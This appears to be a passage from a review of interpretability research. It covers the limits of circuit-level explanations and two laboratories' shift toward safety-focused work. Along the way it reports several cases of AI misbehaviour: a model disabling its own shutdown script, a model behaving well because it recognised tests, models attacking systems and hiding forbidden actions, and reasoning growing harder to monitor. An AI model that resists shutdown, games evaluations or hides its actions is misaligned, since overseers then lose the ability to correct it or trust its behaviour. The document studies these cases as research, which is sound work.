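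#### How far the shallow-rules reading goes

This reading is false as a claim about everything a language model does. Shallow associations between words can't explain why the same 28 neurons add hours, months and plain numbers, or why three boundary heads can together compute how much space is left on a line. In both cases the model computes a quantity that isn't in the prompt, and later parts of the model use it. The rules that produce the quantity may each be crude without being shallow. A rule about remainders after division by 5, for example, applies to the number itself, whatever words surround it.

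The "just statistics" reading may well be right about much of what a model does. Researchers choose which behaviours to study and publish the ones they manage to explain. A tidy mechanism is easier to find than many small associations, so the published cases probably make models look tidier than they are. The untidy remainder can look like the many additions the name circuit needed before it reproduced most of the model's errors.

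The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has reached a similar view from experience. A note in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes networks as having some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and "a long tail of increasingly messy and arcane heuristics that also ...". The team thinks past successes came from concentrating on the legible part and that researchers have made little progress on the rest. If so, the claim that models are "just statistics" is hardest to test on these heuristics, which it might describe best.

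Nobody has measured how the two parts compare in size. To do so, researchers would have to sample ordinary predictions at random, rather than pick tasks that look explainable, and count how many depend on a mechanism that carries over to new inputs.

### How much of a current model has an account

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its interpretability research, says of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The detailed accounts cover only a few tasks, usually predicting one token at the end of a short prompt. The most capable model they cover is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is now two years old, and even for that model the graphs were satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts.

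Newer methods work on larger models but are used to answer a narrower question. Cammarata reports that neurons are about as easy to interpret in open models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, as in the smaller ones he studied. This doesn't explain how the neurons together produce an answer. testingthewaters adds that outsiders can't check whether such findings hold for the laboratories' own models, whose architectures are secret.

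Long reasoning is the largest gap. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and it runs once for each of them, but an attribution graph explains only a single token. If an answer took 5,000 tokens and each pruned graph had 300 nodes, the full set would have 1.5 million nodes. The set would still leave out sampling, which is an essential part of the process. The program that runs the model often picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and every later token depends on that pick. Models that use tools or talk to a user over many turns also depend on outside text. The Google DeepMind team lists sampling, tool calls and long interactions among the reasons near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach.

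The written reasoning gives people something to read, which no earlier kind of model offered. But it does not always match the computation, as Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 showed. Barez and colleagues warn of an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it, which may widen as models grow.

### Why two laboratories changed their main aim

On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues wrote that the Google DeepMind team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI and measure its progress on concrete tasks. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had already reported a change in Nanda's hopes after interviewing him that July. Some of the group had done circuit research themselves. Nanda worked out the Clock method in a toy network, and others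 took part in the studies of copy suppression and additive fact recall.

They give several reasons for their disappointment. Sparse autoencoders still make substantial errors when they reconstruct a model's activations. Larger autoencoders keep finding new concepts in what had been error, so the errors aren't just noise from overlapping features. When researchers remove part of a model, other parts compensate, which makes ablation results harder to interpret. Methods for training readable models show no sign of becoming efficient enough for the leading systems. The team also no longer considers tiny models such as GPT-2 small generally useful for exploration, because they are so far from current systems that a finding may be a quirk (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). That concern applies to much of the evidence in the table above.

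The team's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of existing safety tests because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They got the best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without having to find a circuit, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them. The team concedes that the vector might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, which could have caused part of the rise, but doubts that this happened.

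Sometimes the team didn't use the model's internals at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, the model always complied.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, posted on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. Jack Lindsey had led the case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so this change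 comes from the group that produced the most detailed circuits in a commercial model.

The reasons Lindsey puts first concern urgency more than failure. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and people need to find out why. Written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide to how models reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens Google DeepMind's advice from the year before to try reading a model's reasoning before anything more complicated. It also strengthens the case for looking inside models, whether or not the result is a circuit.

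*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic now uses. The researchers train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the more information the description must have conveyed. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't write this in its output. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods. The descriptions help investigators learn what a vector contains, but they don't explain how the model computed it or what later layers do with it.

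#### Who still wants the full account

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, replied to Google DeepMind within the week in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (5 December 2025). He argues that the ambitious programme is still viable, and points to a series of circuits, including his own team's, that have become simpler and more rigorously tested. He thinks that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on. The obvious difficulty is the compute needed to train the sparse models that his team's circuits come from.

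Cammarata is even more hopeful because, if a network's own neurons are already readable, researchers can skip the substitute models whose errors discouraged the Google DeepMind team and use AI agents to test large numbers of explanations. Outside the companies, *Reverse engineering*, part of a 2025 review of AI safety research, names Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey, Sheridan Feucht and David Bau among those working towards the full account.

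Other critics object to the reasoning behind the pivot. One reader replied to Google DeepMind's post that important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have supplied one. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a more practical complaint. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and if researchers judge this work only by whether it beats methods that need fewer, the work that wins those comparisons will survive whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The post also criticises verbal descriptions of activations, because nobody can trace which part of the vector led to which words, and the describing model may make things up.

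The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Google DeepMind's team calls reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't ask anyone to stop. It asks researchers to test ambitious work the same way as any other, by using it to make predictions that could turn out to be false. Some of the circuits in the table already do well by that standard, since researchers used the accounts of line breaks and of the name task to find inputs that caused new errors.
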